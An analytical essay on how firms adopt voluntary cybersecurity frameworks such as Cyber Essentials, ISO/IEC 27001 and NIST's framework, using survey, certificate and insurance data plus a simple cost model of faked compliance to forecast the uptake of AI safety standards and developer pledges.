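# What the uptake of voluntary cybersecurity frameworks predicts for AI safety standards

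## What counts as a voluntary security framework, and why compare it with AI standards?

A voluntary security framework is a published set of practices for protecting computer systems and data that no law requires organisations to follow. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have issued many of them since the 2000s. A control is a single protective measure in a framework, such as requiring a second login factor. An organisation can declare that it meets a framework (self-attestation) or have an outside body declare it (certification).

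AI standards have begun to take the same form. Since 2023, public bodies have published frameworks for managing AI risks, and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have made promises to governments about safety and testing. These efforts are young, so there is little direct evidence of how well they work. Security frameworks have a far longer record, which gives some basis for estimating how the AI versions will fare.

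### The security schemes

"Voluntary" covers a wide range, from documents that nobody checks to conditions for selling to a government.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator, published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. The framework lists outcomes under six headings (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and lets organizations choose how to achieve them. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency does not certify organizations against the framework and has no plans to start. Private firms face no direct penalty for ignoring it, although some companies require their suppliers to use it and a 2017 executive order made it mandatory for federal agencies.

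**ISO/IEC 27001** is an international standard for running an information security management system, as the UK government's *Cyber Security Longitudinal Study Wave 5 Main report* calls it. Auditors check whether an organisation has a process for managing risk, not whether its systems withstand attack. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes management-system standards like this one but leaves certification to outside bodies. ISO notes that these bodies don't need accreditation, which is independent confirmation that they are competent. A firm that fails an audit loses the certificate and any business that depended on it.

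In a **SOC 2** examination, an accountant assesses a service company, such as a cloud-storage provider, against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and issues an auditor's report. In the fuller "type 2" version, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed and worked throughout a stated period, according to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). Only parties who know the system well enough may use the report. A company can lose customers over a poor opinion, and a careless auditor risks action by the professional body, according to a notice in AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* about allegations against one compliance vendor.

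The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers businesses that handle card payments. Card companies set up the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to write it. The council does not penalize businesses that fail to comply, but individual card brands may, according to the council's *What are the consequences to my business if I do not comply* (2012). The acquiring bank, which processes the merchant's card payments, does most of the monitoring. No schedule of penalties is public, but Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, cite industry reports of penalties from $5,000 to $100,000 a month.

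**Cyber Essentials** is a British government scheme built on five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and software updates. A company called IASME delivers it for the National Cyber Security Centre. IASME's *Cyber Essentials* explains that an applicant fills in a questionnaire, a senior person vouches for the answers, and a licensed assessor reviews them. The assessor does not test the computers unless the firm applies for Cyber Essentials Plus, in which auditors examine a sample of user devices and every internet gateway and internet-facing server. An applicant that fails can revise its answers and resubmit. The worst consequence of failing is going without a certificate that some contracts require.

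**FedRAMP**, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, vets cloud services for US agencies. On the older route, FedRAMP had independent assessors test a service, and each agency then authorised its own use. Under the current policy, FedRAMP must assess a service itself before granting its own certification, though it may call on independent assessors, according to its *Updating to 2026 Rules*. Providers can also lose certification. After some did not answer a test of their security inboxes, FedRAMP (2026) gave those in remediation until 4 August to submit a corrective plan or lose certification the next day.

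The US defence contractor rules, the **Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification** (CMMC), make NIST 800-171 a condition of doing business. NIST 800-171 sets out how to protect sensitive government information. Alert Logic, a security vendor, describes CMMC as mandatory for defence contractors and their supply chains. Depending on how sensitive the information is, the contractor, an outside assessor or the Defense Department carries out the assessment, and a contractor without the required status cannot win the contract.

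Several of these schemes are voluntary only in that organisations can choose not to take card payments or sell to the Pentagon. A framework is de facto mandatory when no law requires it but an organisation needs it to win contracts, obtain insurance or avoid liability.

### The AI counterparts

Two of the AI schemes come from the same publishers as their cybersecurity counterparts. NIST issued its **AI Risk Management Framework** in 2023 for voluntary use. Like the Cybersecurity Framework, it organises activities under broad functions, and NIST does not penalise private firms that disregard it. **ISO/IEC 42001**, also from 2023, is a management-system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. As with ISO/IEC 27001, outside bodies certify against it, and a firm that fails an audit loses the certificate.

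**Company pledges to governments** have no close equivalent among the security schemes, because the company making the pledge also has a large say in what it promises. Leading AI laboratories made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, checked those commitments against frameworks borrowed from security and found gaps in governance, pre-release reviews and post-release monitoring. More recent agreements involve governments in testing. In May 2026 Microsoft announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it would work with the US centre and Britain's AI Security Institute to test its frontier models and assess their safeguards. Breaking a pledge usually harms only the company's reputation, unless a contract or a law on misleading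 statements applies.

### Why security is a useful comparison

*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops that looked at banking, workplace safety, green building and medical devices alongside cybersecurity. The organisers picked cybersecurity because it shares many of AI's difficulties and is further along in regulation, standards and professional training. In both fields the technology changes quickly, so a standard tied to one design soon becomes outdated. Security also involves adversaries who adapt.

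Most writers who compare AI standards with security frameworks are looking for things to copy. Ee and colleagues point to a NIST catalogue of about 1,000 detailed security controls in 20 families, and note that nothing similar existed for AI in October 2023. The history is useful for deciding what a good standard should contain, but it is less encouraging about whether firms will follow one. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls sixty years of setting security standards and testing against them "at best a partial success", and suggests that the politics behind the failures may recur with AI.

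The strongest reason to compare security frameworks with AI standards is that they involve many of the same institutions. NIST and ISO have reused their own templates for AI, certification bodies can sell AI audits to their existing security clients, and the customers, insurers and courts that might reward a certificate are often the same in both fields. If these arrangements led organizations to comply only on paper in security, we have reason to expect some of that in AI.

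### Five things "adoption" can mean

A claim that some share of firms has "adopted" a framework may refer to any of five quantities:

- **Awareness:** the firm has heard of the framework.
- **Claimed use:** the firm tells a customer, regulator or survey interviewer that it follows the framework.
- **Certification:** an outside body has issued a statement, still valid, that the firm meets the standard.
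- **Controls in place:** the protective measures are running on the firm's systems, whatever the paperwork looks like.
- **Fewer incidents:** the firm suffers less harm than it would have without the framework.

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK science and technology department (DSIT), covered 2,112 businesses interviewed in late 2025. Some 17% had heard of the Cyber Essentials scheme and 5% said they adhered to it, yet 24% reported controls in all five of its areas. Some firms therefore had the controls without knowing of the scheme, presumably because an IT supplier or a default setting had put them there, so low awareness is weak evidence of low protection.

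Firms' claims to use a framework are also unreliable evidence that they are certified. DSIT asked firms whether they recalled adhering to Cyber Essentials, but it describes the same 5% as "holding" it in its summary. 18% of businesses did not know whether they adhered to Cyber Essentials, its Plus tier or ISO 27001, even though the interviewer had asked for the person most responsible for cyber security. The 24% is also self-reported, and nobody inspected the firms' machines.

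The last step, from controls to incidents, is the easiest to misread, because comparing adopters with non-adopters at a single moment can wrongly suggest that security standards cause breaches. Among large businesses, 70% reported all five sets of controls, and 69% had identified a breach or attack in the past year. Only 42% of micro businesses, those with fewer than ten staff, had identified one. Large firms are bigger targets, and they are probably better at noticing attacks, which matters because the survey can count only the attacks that firms noticed. Incidents can also lead organisations to improve their controls. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* found that organisations that had suffered an incident with a tangible impact were more likely to show improved adherence to the five controls later.

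Results from volunteers can overstate how much a whole sector has improved. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, records a rise of about 32% in the use of recommended controls at 146 water utilities. Those utilities had asked for an assessment, so they were probably more motivated than other utilities.

### When a firm adopts, and when it fakes

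A simple model of the firm's decision helps to distinguish these meanings. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to obtain a certificate. The certificate has four possible benefits and two costs, all measured in money per year.

- **R** is added profit from contracts. One small firm told DSIT's interviewers that it was looking into Cyber Essentials purely because clients were asking for it.
- **I** is the saving on insurance. A charity in the same survey said that cover would be "prohibitively expensive" without the certificate.
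- **D** is the value of legal protection. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, discusses an Ohio law that favours businesses with appropriate controls, such as those in the NIST framework.
- **L** is the firm's own losses avoided, because the controls stop some attacks.
- **K** is the cost of the controls. It can be large: one manufacturer said its machines ran on old software that would not comply.
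- **A** is the cost of the audit. For basic Cyber Essentials it runs from £320 to £600 plus tax, depending on the size of the firm.

Honest adoption pays when the benefits exceed the costs:

R + I + D + L > K + A

Now let the firm obtain the certificate without putting the controls in place. It still collects R, I and D, and it still pays A. It saves K but gives up L, because controls that do not exist stop no attacks. It also runs a risk: with probability q someone catches it, and it then pays a penalty P, which includes fines, lost contracts and any protection a court withdraws. The two payoffs are:

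Honest: R + I + D + L − K − A

Faking: R + I + D − A − qP

Faking beats honesty when the faking payoff is the larger. R, I, D and A stand on both sides and cancel, which leaves:

K > L + qP

This condition compares faking only with honest adoption. R + I + D must also exceed A + qP for faking to beat doing nothing.

A firm can meet the first condition and fall far short of the second. In an invented example, a firm of 30 people has R of £6,000, no gain from insurance or law, K of £5,000, L of £200 and an audit fee of £440. Honest adoption leaves it £760 better off, so it meets the first condition. But if the chance of being caught is 1% and the penalty is £20,000, faking leaves it £5,360 better off. With the same chance of being caught, the penalty would have to reach £480,000 for honest adoption to pay as much as faking.

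Because R cancels out, a customer who insists on certificates raises R and draws more firms into the scheme, but does not make an honest certificate more attractive than a fake one. That choice depends only on K, L, q and P, unless the legal protection requires a firm to have the controls and a court would check, as under a law like Ohio's. In that case a firm that fakes its certificate doesn't get D, and the condition for faking tightens to K > L + D + qP.

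In security, the terms that should keep firms honest are often small. DSIT found that the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and even the 95th percentile was only £4,000. These are perceived costs, and a survey of this size will miss rare disasters, but firms act on perceived costs. Park and Hastings calculate that the highest reported PCI DSS fine, $1.2 million a year, would be 0.00089% of revenue for a company the size of Meta. They add that the acquiring bank has a commercial reason to be lenient with a merchant, which lowers q.

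Neither condition includes harm to outsiders. If a shop leaks its customers' card details, the customers' losses count only to the extent that they cause the shop lost sales, claims or fines. A control that costs £5,000 and saves the firm £200 looks like a bad purchase to the firm, even if it saves other people £500,000. The same problem arises when an AI developer's model might injure people who aren't its customers. Lawmakers can partly correct this by making the developer liable, which raises L, or by punishing false claims, which raises P.

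### From past cases to a forecast

Past schemes can support conditional forecasts. We can identify which terms were large when a security framework spread, or when it spread only on paper, and then ask how large the same terms are for AI. For example, if big corporate buyers began to demand ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, R would rise, so the number of certificates should rise too. The share that reflected real practice would depend on how closely auditors checked and on the consequences of a false claim, and the buyers' demand alone would change neither.

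The record can't be used to estimate how likely buyers are to make that demand, which depends on politics and on events such as a serious accident. It also can't provide precise percentages, because there are only about seven major schemes and they are not independent. CMMC is based on a NIST document, for example, and firms often hold several certificates at once. The sample is also skewed toward frameworks that survived, since those that everyone ignored left few statistics. Data are patchy even for the famous ones. In 2022, eight years after NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework, GAO found that the responsible agencies had determined the extent of its adoption in only 3 of 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

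A forecast made this way is most reliable about direction, for example that the number of certificates will rise once contracts depend on them. It is less reliable about size and speed, and least reliable about how much harm AI standards will prevent. Security incidents are common enough to count in a yearly survey, but the worst accidents that AI standards are meant to prevent would be rare or unprecedented, and uptake figures from cybersecurity cannot show how often they would have happened without the standards.

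## Who adopts a voluntary security framework?

Large firms, technology firms and firms whose customers ask for proof of security are the most likely to adopt a voluntary security framework. The number of adopters is harder to establish. Britain has good figures for Cyber Essentials because one company records every certificate, but the United States has only fragmentary data on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which has no certificate to count.

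### The NIST framework

US policy divides critical infrastructure, such as banking, electricity and water, into 16 sectors and makes nine federal agencies responsible for helping them. In 2018, four years after NIST published its framework, GAO found that none of the nine agencies had measured the framework's use. The industry councils for the 16 sectors had no measures either, because they generally do not collect such data from firms. A trade association and some universities had tried to measure use in particular sectors, but none produced a sector-wide figure.

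Little had changed by 2020. Two of the agencies had developed a method, two had begun developing one and five had none. GAO also interviewed 12 selected organisations in six sectors, and all of them said they used the framework fully or in part. They reported benefits such as identifying risks and working to common standards, though some had gained more than others. This sample is too small and selective to estimate overall uptake.

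By 2022 the count had reached the three sectors mentioned earlier, with first steps in four more and nothing in the other nine. GAO considered the three successes, but the evidence for this is weak.

- **Defence.** About 95% of the Defense Department's contracts, leaving aside those for off-the-shelf products, contained a clause requiring NIST 800-171. A clause shows that the contractor promised to put the controls in place, not that it did. The department's inspector general had reported in 2019 that officials did not consistently track this.
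- **Government facilities.** The figures covered federal agencies, which have to use the framework anyway. In 2018 officials judged 71 of 96 agencies to be at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of it.
- **Water.** The Environmental Protection Agency counted 146 of 264 eligible utilities as adopters, or 55%. At their first assessment those utilities reported carrying out 38% of the framework's activities, and after two follow-ups 50%. The 32% rise mentioned earlier is this increase of 12 percentage points. A utility could therefore count as an adopter with half the framework undone.

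In other sectors, the agencies relied mostly on voluntary survey responses. The Energy Department polled 145 security experts at 77 companies, and 71% of respondents reported using the framework, most of them together with the department's own assessment model. In a survey of small and medium-sized technology businesses, 63 of 100 said they used it. Hospitals that answered a later survey had adopted 70.7% of the framework. The hospital figure isn't comparable to the other two because it measures how much of the framework the respondents used, not how many hospitals used it. The samples are also small. The technology survey covered eight sectors with thousands of businesses each, and none of the eight had more than 40 respondents.

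The Department of Agriculture had even less success measuring adoption. It sent questions to about 350 representatives of food and farming organisations and got too few answers to use. By January 2025 it had concluded that adoption in the sector was unknown, in part because organisations were unwilling to share the information. It reached the same conclusion about improvements from using the framework, and GAO closed its recommendation on improvements as implemented.

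Agencies said they could not measure the framework's use partly because it is voluntary. Firms do not have to report on it, and the Treasury pointed out that it cannot compel banks to answer. The agencies also lacked precise measures of improvement and a central place to gather results. Officials and industry councils said firms had trouble adopting the framework because they were short of money or skilled staff, had other priorities, or faced other requirements that got in the way. Treasury officials added that financial firms concentrate on what their regulators require and were unlikely to adopt the framework unless regulators insisted. As of February 2026, the Treasury had not identified any steps it had taken to develop a measure of improvement across the financial sector.

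NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also has no certificate, no register and no duty to report. Its uptake will be just as hard to count unless a regulator requires firms to say whether they use it.

### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials has grown steadily since the British government launched it in 2014. Certification bodies awarded more than 15,000 certificates a year by 2019 and more than 30,000 by 2022. In the year to March 2025, according to IASME, they issued 37,298 standard certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates, 19% more than the year before. Official totals often add the two together, which counts some organisations twice because a firm must hold the standard certificate before it can get Plus.

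The UK government's *Cyber Essentials management information* (2024) gives quarterly certificate counts, and CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) converts them into shares of firms. CyberSmart, a security vendor, divided the number of standard certificates issued in a year by the number of private businesses with employees. Because a certificate lasts 12 months, the number issued in a year roughly equals the number in force at the end of that year.

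| Firm size | Businesses | Certificates, year to June 2026 | Share | Share two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (1–9 employees) | 1,150,875 | 16,555 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Small (10–49) | 220,085 | 16,237 | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| Medium (50–249) | 38,435 | 9,151 | 23.8% | 17.6% |
| Large (250 or more) | 8,335 | 4,302 | 51.6% | 40.4% |
| All with employees | 1,417,730 | 46,245 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

If we also include the 4.3 million businesses that employ nobody but their owners, the overall share drops to 0.8%.

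The arithmetic is consistent with government figures. The business counts come from the Department for Business and Trade's *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2025* (2025). For the year to March 2025, CyberSmart's quarterly numbers add up to 37,300 standard and 11,944 Plus certificates, within a few certificates of IASME's totals, and they divide among the four firm sizes in the same proportions.

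The 52% figure for large firms is still probably too high. According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*, charities, schools, universities and local authorities also hold certificates, but the business count excludes the public and non-profit sectors. Many universities and councils have more than 250 staff, so they raise the large-firm certificate count but not the number of large firms. A big company may also certify several of its networks separately.

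No published figure removes these duplicates. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* (2023) gives 27,027 "unique" certified organisations for the year to May 2023. But that is just all 35,434 certificates minus the 8,407 Plus certificates, so a company with three standard certificates would apparently still count three times.

In DSIT's breaches survey in late 2025, 35% of large businesses said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, up from 21% a year earlier. CyberSmart's method gives 48% for the year to December 2025. The survey reached only 155 large businesses, so its figure could easily be off by seven or eight points, and some respondents won't have known that their firm was certified. A reasonable estimate is that between a third and a half of large private firms have adopted Cyber Essentials.

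Among small firms the mismatch is reversed. About 12% said they adhered to the scheme, but there were only enough certificates for 6.7%. Claims also exceed certificates across all businesses. DSIT's 5% corresponds to about 71,000 businesses, but certification bodies issued only 42,200 standard certificates in 2025, some of them to charities and public bodies. On these figures, about 40% of the businesses claiming adherence had no current certificate, though rounding and sampling error make this a rough estimate. Their answers may still have been truthful, because DSIT asked whether they adhered to the scheme, not whether they held a certificate. Some may also have let a certificate lapse or confused it with something else.

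Self-reported adherence can also overstate growth. The share of businesses reporting adherence rose by about two-thirds in a year, from 3% to 5%, while the number of certificates rose by 18%.

The number of certificates has grown, but the share of businesses reporting controls in all five areas of the scheme fell from 29% in 2020/21 to 24% in 2025/26. About 3% of employers are certified, so the scheme is too small to have much effect on that share either way.

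### Why one survey finds 5% and another 30%

The British government also runs a longitudinal survey, in which it tries to interview the same organisations each year. In mid-2025, 30% of the businesses surveyed reported adhering to Cyber Essentials, six times the share in the breaches survey.

Nearly all of the gap comes from firm size. The longitudinal survey covers only businesses with 50 or more employees and charities with an income above £1 million. The UK has about 46,800 businesses of that size, or 3.3% of employers. The breaches survey covers businesses of every size, and DSIT weights the results to match the population, so micro firms' answers dominate the total.

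The certificate counts show the same pattern. In the year to June 2025, medium and large organisations obtained about 11,600 standard certificates, enough to cover 25% of medium and large businesses. The equivalent share for all employers was 2.7%. Each survey's figure is therefore slightly above the share implied by the certificates for the firms it covers. The UK government warns against comparing the two surveys' results directly, because their questions also differ, and it uses the breaches survey for national figures.

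Someone could accurately quote either number as the adoption rate for a security framework or an AI standard, but "thirty per cent of businesses" would mislead readers who assumed it included very small businesses such as corner shops.

The longitudinal survey is more useful for trends among bigger firms. The share of surveyed businesses claiming Cyber Essentials rose from 14% in 2021 to 30% in 2025. Part of the latest rise may come from better-informed respondents, since the share who did not know which standards their firm followed fell from 20% to 11% between 2024 and 2025. The share claiming ISO/IEC 27001 rose only from 15% to 17% over the same period.

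Individual answers were far less stable than these totals suggest. Of the organisations that claimed Cyber Essentials at one interview, 39% apparently no longer did at the next. That figure includes some that had moved to Cyber Essentials Plus or ISO/IEC 27001. But CyberSmart estimates that 85% to 90% of certificates are renewed each year. The estimate is approximate because it divides a quarter's renewals by the certificates issued in the same quarter a year earlier, without following individual firms. Even so, the gap suggests that people's answers about their firm's certificates changed more often than the certificates did.

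### ISO/IEC 27001 and the technology sector

ISO/IEC 27001 is well known but not especially common, and it has spread mainly among information and communication technology (ICT) companies. ISO's survey found 36,362 valid certificates worldwide, according to Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues (2021), in *Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies*. ISO's quality management standard had nearly 900,000, and its environmental management standard had over 300,000.

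Mirtsch and colleagues surveyed 125 certified companies in Germany, where there were 1,175 valid certificates. They asked the companies about motives, effects and obstacles, and compared ICT companies with the rest to explain why so few firms outside the ICT sector had adopted the standard. Earlier surveys of adopters had included at most 25 certified firms.

Their explanation starts from the idea of a preventive innovation, which an organisation adopts now to avoid harm later. The benefit is hard to see because nothing happens when the innovation works. This fits an earlier survey of 152 uncertified firms in Cyprus, where the main reason for not adopting was that firms could not express the benefits in money. In the model of the firm's decision set out above, the losses a firm avoids, L, may be large in reality and still count for little when managers decide.

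In an earlier study, Mirtsch and two other researchers searched the websites of German firms for mentions of the certificate. This let them compare certified firms with uncertified ones, which a survey of certified firms cannot do. Larger firms, ICT firms and firms with innovative products were more likely to have the certificate. Many of the certified firms also held certificates for other ISO management standards. A firm that already runs one such system has document templates, internal audits and a relationship with a certification body, so adding a second is probably cheaper. The same would apply to a firm that adds ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, to ISO/IEC 27001.

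*Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026) examined the websites of 97 ICT firms in Finland and found that 35 of them (36%) held the certificate. The rate for Finnish business as a whole is probably much lower. The certified firms evidently expected customers and investors to care, since they advertised the certificate on their websites and in annual reports and press releases, though some did so much more than others. The researchers found four themes in the reports and press releases: resilience to attacks, continuous improvement, compliance with regulations, and trust and reputation.

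It is less clear whether investors do care. Mirtsch and colleagues review three studies of how certification affected firms' finances or share prices. One looked at 32 American companies and found no significant effect. Another compared 25 certified firms in Europe and the United States with similar uncertified ones and also found no effect. The largest, with 111 listed American firms, found that share prices rose more than expected after firms announced their certification, especially for manufacturers and financial firms. This positive result deserves more weight because the smaller studies could easily have missed a modest effect, but only one of the three studies found it.

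The smaller surveys that Mirtsch and colleagues review also differ on how much customers influence adoption. Firms generally named better security as their first motive and marketing as their second. But in a Saudi study of eight certified firms, customer requirements were not a major motive. Researchers attributed the Czech Republic's fairly high adoption rate to a new national cybersecurity law. Motives probably differ between countries because firms face different pressures.

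### Customers and cost

British firms must give a reason when they apply for Cyber Essentials. CyberSmart tabulated the reasons for the 46,147 standard certificates in the four quarters to June 2026. The most common, at 39.7%, was to give customers confidence. Another 12.4% of applicants needed the certificate for a commercial contract and 11.5% for a government one. Together, these customer-related reasons accounted for nearly two-thirds of the certificates. Only 30% of applicants said their main aim was to improve security.

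CyberSmart classes 71% of the certificates as voluntary because no outside party had required them. That probably overstates how freely firms chose, as CyberSmart acknowledges. A supplier that certifies "to give confidence" may know that a customer is about to demand it.

Firms that have never held a certificate give similar reasons for considering one. In 2023, DSIT asked 74 of them what would make them consider certification. Of these, 58% said a contract that required it, 47% said a requirement from customers and 35% said a request from their own senior leaders. Almost two-thirds had never heard of the scheme, although eight in ten already saw cyber security as very important, so indifference was not the main obstacle.

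In the latest breaches survey, 26% of large businesses required Cyber Essentials from suppliers, up from 10% a year earlier. Among businesses of all sizes, the figure was 3%. Customers will rarely ask for a certificate from a micro firm that sells to other micro firms or to the public, which helps to explain why so few micro firms have one.

Cost is also a barrier for small firms. The audit for the basic certificate costs a few hundred pounds, but DSIT's evaluation put the average total cost of getting certified at £4,941, including consultants, new equipment and changes to software and policies. Department for Business and Trade figures imply that employers with fewer than ten staff have an average turnover of about £600,000, so the average certification cost would be 0.8% of a year's sales. Many micro firms will spend less because they have fewer computers to fix, but they are also less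 likely to have anyone who knows how to fix them, and in most of them the owner or manager handles the certification.

Large firms can afford the work, but the scheme's fixed list of controls is hard to apply across thousands of machines, some of them old. When DSIT asked users to rate the controls' appropriateness from one to ten, large organisations gave 6.5 and micro ones 6.6, against 7.1 overall. Half of large firms still have a certificate or something close to it, so the benefits must usually outweigh the trouble.

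Firms that gave up their certificates most often said they could not keep up with changes to the controls (28%), or that certification cost too much (23%) or took too much time (19%). Only 47 lapsed users answered, so each percentage represents about a dozen firms. Nearly half had left after their first year. If this holds more widely, firms find out at the first renewal whether the certificate has brought in enough business to be worth the upkeep.

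Frontier AI developers resemble the companies most likely to adopt a voluntary security framework. They are large technology companies that sell to other businesses and can easily afford an audit. The record of these frameworks therefore gives reason to expect low uptake of AI certificates among the small firms that build products on frontier models, but not among the frontier developers themselves.

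### The Secure by Design pledge

Certificates are a poor guide to what happens when companies make public promises to a government, as AI developers have done. The nearest equivalent in security is the Secure by Design pledge, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched in May 2024 for makers of business software. A company that signs promises to make a good-faith effort, within a year, to work towards seven goals:

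- get more customers to use a second login factor
- reduce the use of default passwords
- cut at least one whole class of software flaw
- get more customers to install security updates
- publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws
- publish accurate and prompt records of flaws in its products
- make it easier for customers to find evidence of a break-in

Sixty-eight companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business, signed at the launch, and more than 250 had signed by January 2025. Cyber Essentials grew more slowly, taking years to become common even among large firms.

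The model would predict this difference in speed, because signing takes very little money or effort. A company pays no audit fee and can sign before it has put any control in place. The pledge is not legally binding, and each signer chooses how to meet the goals and measure its progress. CISA asked companies that could not show progress to explain what they had tried, but it set no penalty for failing. A company therefore gets good publicity as soon as it signs and can decide later how much work to do.

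The number of signatures also doesn't measure uptake as defined here. Nobody has a list of all the companies that could have signed, so the share that did can't be calculated.

Some of the goals are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can look up whether a company has published a policy for reporting security flaws, but only the company knows what share of its customers have turned on two-factor authentication. It can choose whether to release that figure and which products to include. Similarly, outsiders can confirm that an AI developer has published a safety policy, as it pledged to do, but they usually have to take its word that staff followed the policy before releasing a model.

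## Are adopters more secure?

Organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate claim on their cyber insurance far less often than those without one. Nobody knows how much of the difference is due to the certificate, because careful firms are probably more likely to get one. The scheme's five controls very likely block many common attacks when a firm applies them properly. The evidence that management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 reduce breaches is much weaker.

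### The 99% figure

Supporters of Cyber Essentials often rely on a result from *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), a government-funded study at Lancaster University. In the study, the scheme's controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities tested (flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use), and none was mitigated without them. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) repeats this result.

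The researchers drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from public lists for 2013 and 2014, replacing any that did not suit the study. They interviewed four small firms (in finance, scientific services, web development and hotels) and modelled the firms' networks on paper. For each vulnerability, they judged whether it applied to each firm's equipment and whether the five controls would stop someone exploiting it. They did not attack any computers to test these judgements.

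The same networks and vulnerabilities appear on both sides of the comparison, so the result can't be due to careful firms choosing to certify.

However, the researchers assumed that firms applied the controls almost perfectly with Cyber Essentials and had almost no protection without it. The hotel scored zero "without" Cyber Essentials even though its office computers already had antivirus software and automatic updates. Most uncertified firms have at least some of the controls, so certification will usually add much less than the jump from 0% to 99% suggests.

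The 99% also includes partial protection. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later version of the study by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, reports that 137 of the 200 vulnerabilities applied to at least one of the four firms. The controls fully mitigated 95 of these (69%), partly mitigated 40 (29%) and did not mitigate the other two. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would stay exposed until the manufacturer released a fix.

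Software updating helped with 87.5% of the vulnerabilities, more than any other control. This is close to true by definition, since installing the fix for a flaw removes it. But the study covered only remote attacks using widely available tools. It left out phishing, dishonest employees and attackers who pick a particular target, so it can't show what share of all incidents the controls would prevent.

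### The insurance figures

The insurance figures cover real firms. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech from October 2024, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said the government had always believed in the scheme and "we can now prove that it does" work. Her evidence was that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. According to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the data came from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification. An earlier figure, based on claims in 2022, was 80%.

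The 80% figure compares certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. This matters because a more generous policy would produce more claims. Clark did not mention adjusting for the firms' size, industry or earlier security, and she did not say how many firms or claims the figure covers.

Differences in size could greatly affect the comparison. The free insurance goes only to UK organisations with turnover below £20 million that certify the whole organisation, according to ICAEW, an accountancy body. If the uncertified group included bigger firms, which report more breaches, the certified group would look safer for that reason alone.

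The gap in claims may also partly reflect how firms got their insurance. Certified firms get the cover automatically, and some may forget they have it. An uncertified firm with the same policy presumably bought it, perhaps because it expected to need it. Both effects would widen the gap even if the controls stopped no attacks.

The 92% figure comes from an insurer's comparison of firms with and without a Cyber Essentials certificate. The UK government's page about the scheme describes it as a result for organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place", but nobody tests a firm's computers for the basic certificate.

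### How selection can produce the gap

Suppose there are two kinds of firm. Careful firms make an insurance claim in 0.5% of years and careless firms in 5%. Certification has no effect on either. Now suppose 95% of certified firms are careful, against 20% of uncertified firms. The yearly claim rates are:

Certified: (0.95 × 0.5%) + (0.05 × 5%) = 0.725%

Uncertified: (0.20 × 0.5%) + (0.80 × 5%) = 4.1%

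Certified firms claim 82% less often, even though the certificate does nothing. That is slightly more than the 80% the government reported for 2022.

The 92% figure is harder to explain by selection alone. With these claim rates, selection can't produce a gap above 90%, because careless firms claim only ten times as often as careful ones. To reach 92%, certification would have to cut each certified firm's claims by about 55%. If 60% of uncertified firms were careful rather than 20%, the cut would have to be about 75%. But if careless firms claimed at 10% a year and 99% of certified firms were careful, selection alone would produce a 93% gap.

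These inputs are invented, and no published figure gives the real ones, so a 92% gap could reflect a large benefit or none. My best guess is somewhere in between, but the insurance data can't show how large the benefit is.

Some selection is likely, because a firm that already has the controls can get the certificate for little more than the audit fee. A firm with old computers and no IT staff has the most to gain in security but also faces the largest bill.

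### Would certified firms have been secure anyway?

DSIT's evaluation was a chance to measure this selection. In late 2023, its contractor surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. The contractor weighted the second group to match the first only on size and UK nation.

The weighting did not remove every difference between the groups. Among certificate holders, 26% also used ISO/IEC 27001, compared with 11% of those never certified. About 72% of the never-certified group used no other security scheme or standard. Certificate holders were evidently more interested in security, or had customers who were.

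The survey asked respondents what they believed rather than measuring successful attacks, partly because such attacks are infrequent and organisations may not want to disclose them. Most certificate holders (82%) were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. But organisations that had never been certified reported similarly high understanding of security and confidence in it, which DSIT thinks probably reflects overconfidence. The confidence of certified firms is therefore weak evidence that the controls made them more secure.

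Certificate holders also rated how fully they would have implemented each control without certification, from one (not at all) to ten (fully). The averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2, and the most common answer for every control was ten. If these answers are accurate, certification changed rather little.

DSIT urges caution about these ratings because certificate holders may have been more security-minded to begin with and may overestimate what they would have done on their own. Only the possible overestimate is a reason to doubt their answers. If holders were already more security-minded, the ratings are accurate and much of the security came before the certificate.

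Some adopters did report changes. One large company told interviewers that Cyber Essentials had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 computers that were at the end of their supported life and that nobody would otherwise have been watching. A charity said it no longer needed extra meetings to approve security work, because it could point to the scheme's requirements. These accounts are more specific than a confidence rating, and they suggest a plausible way certification could help. But 33 interviews with volunteers can't show how common such changes are.

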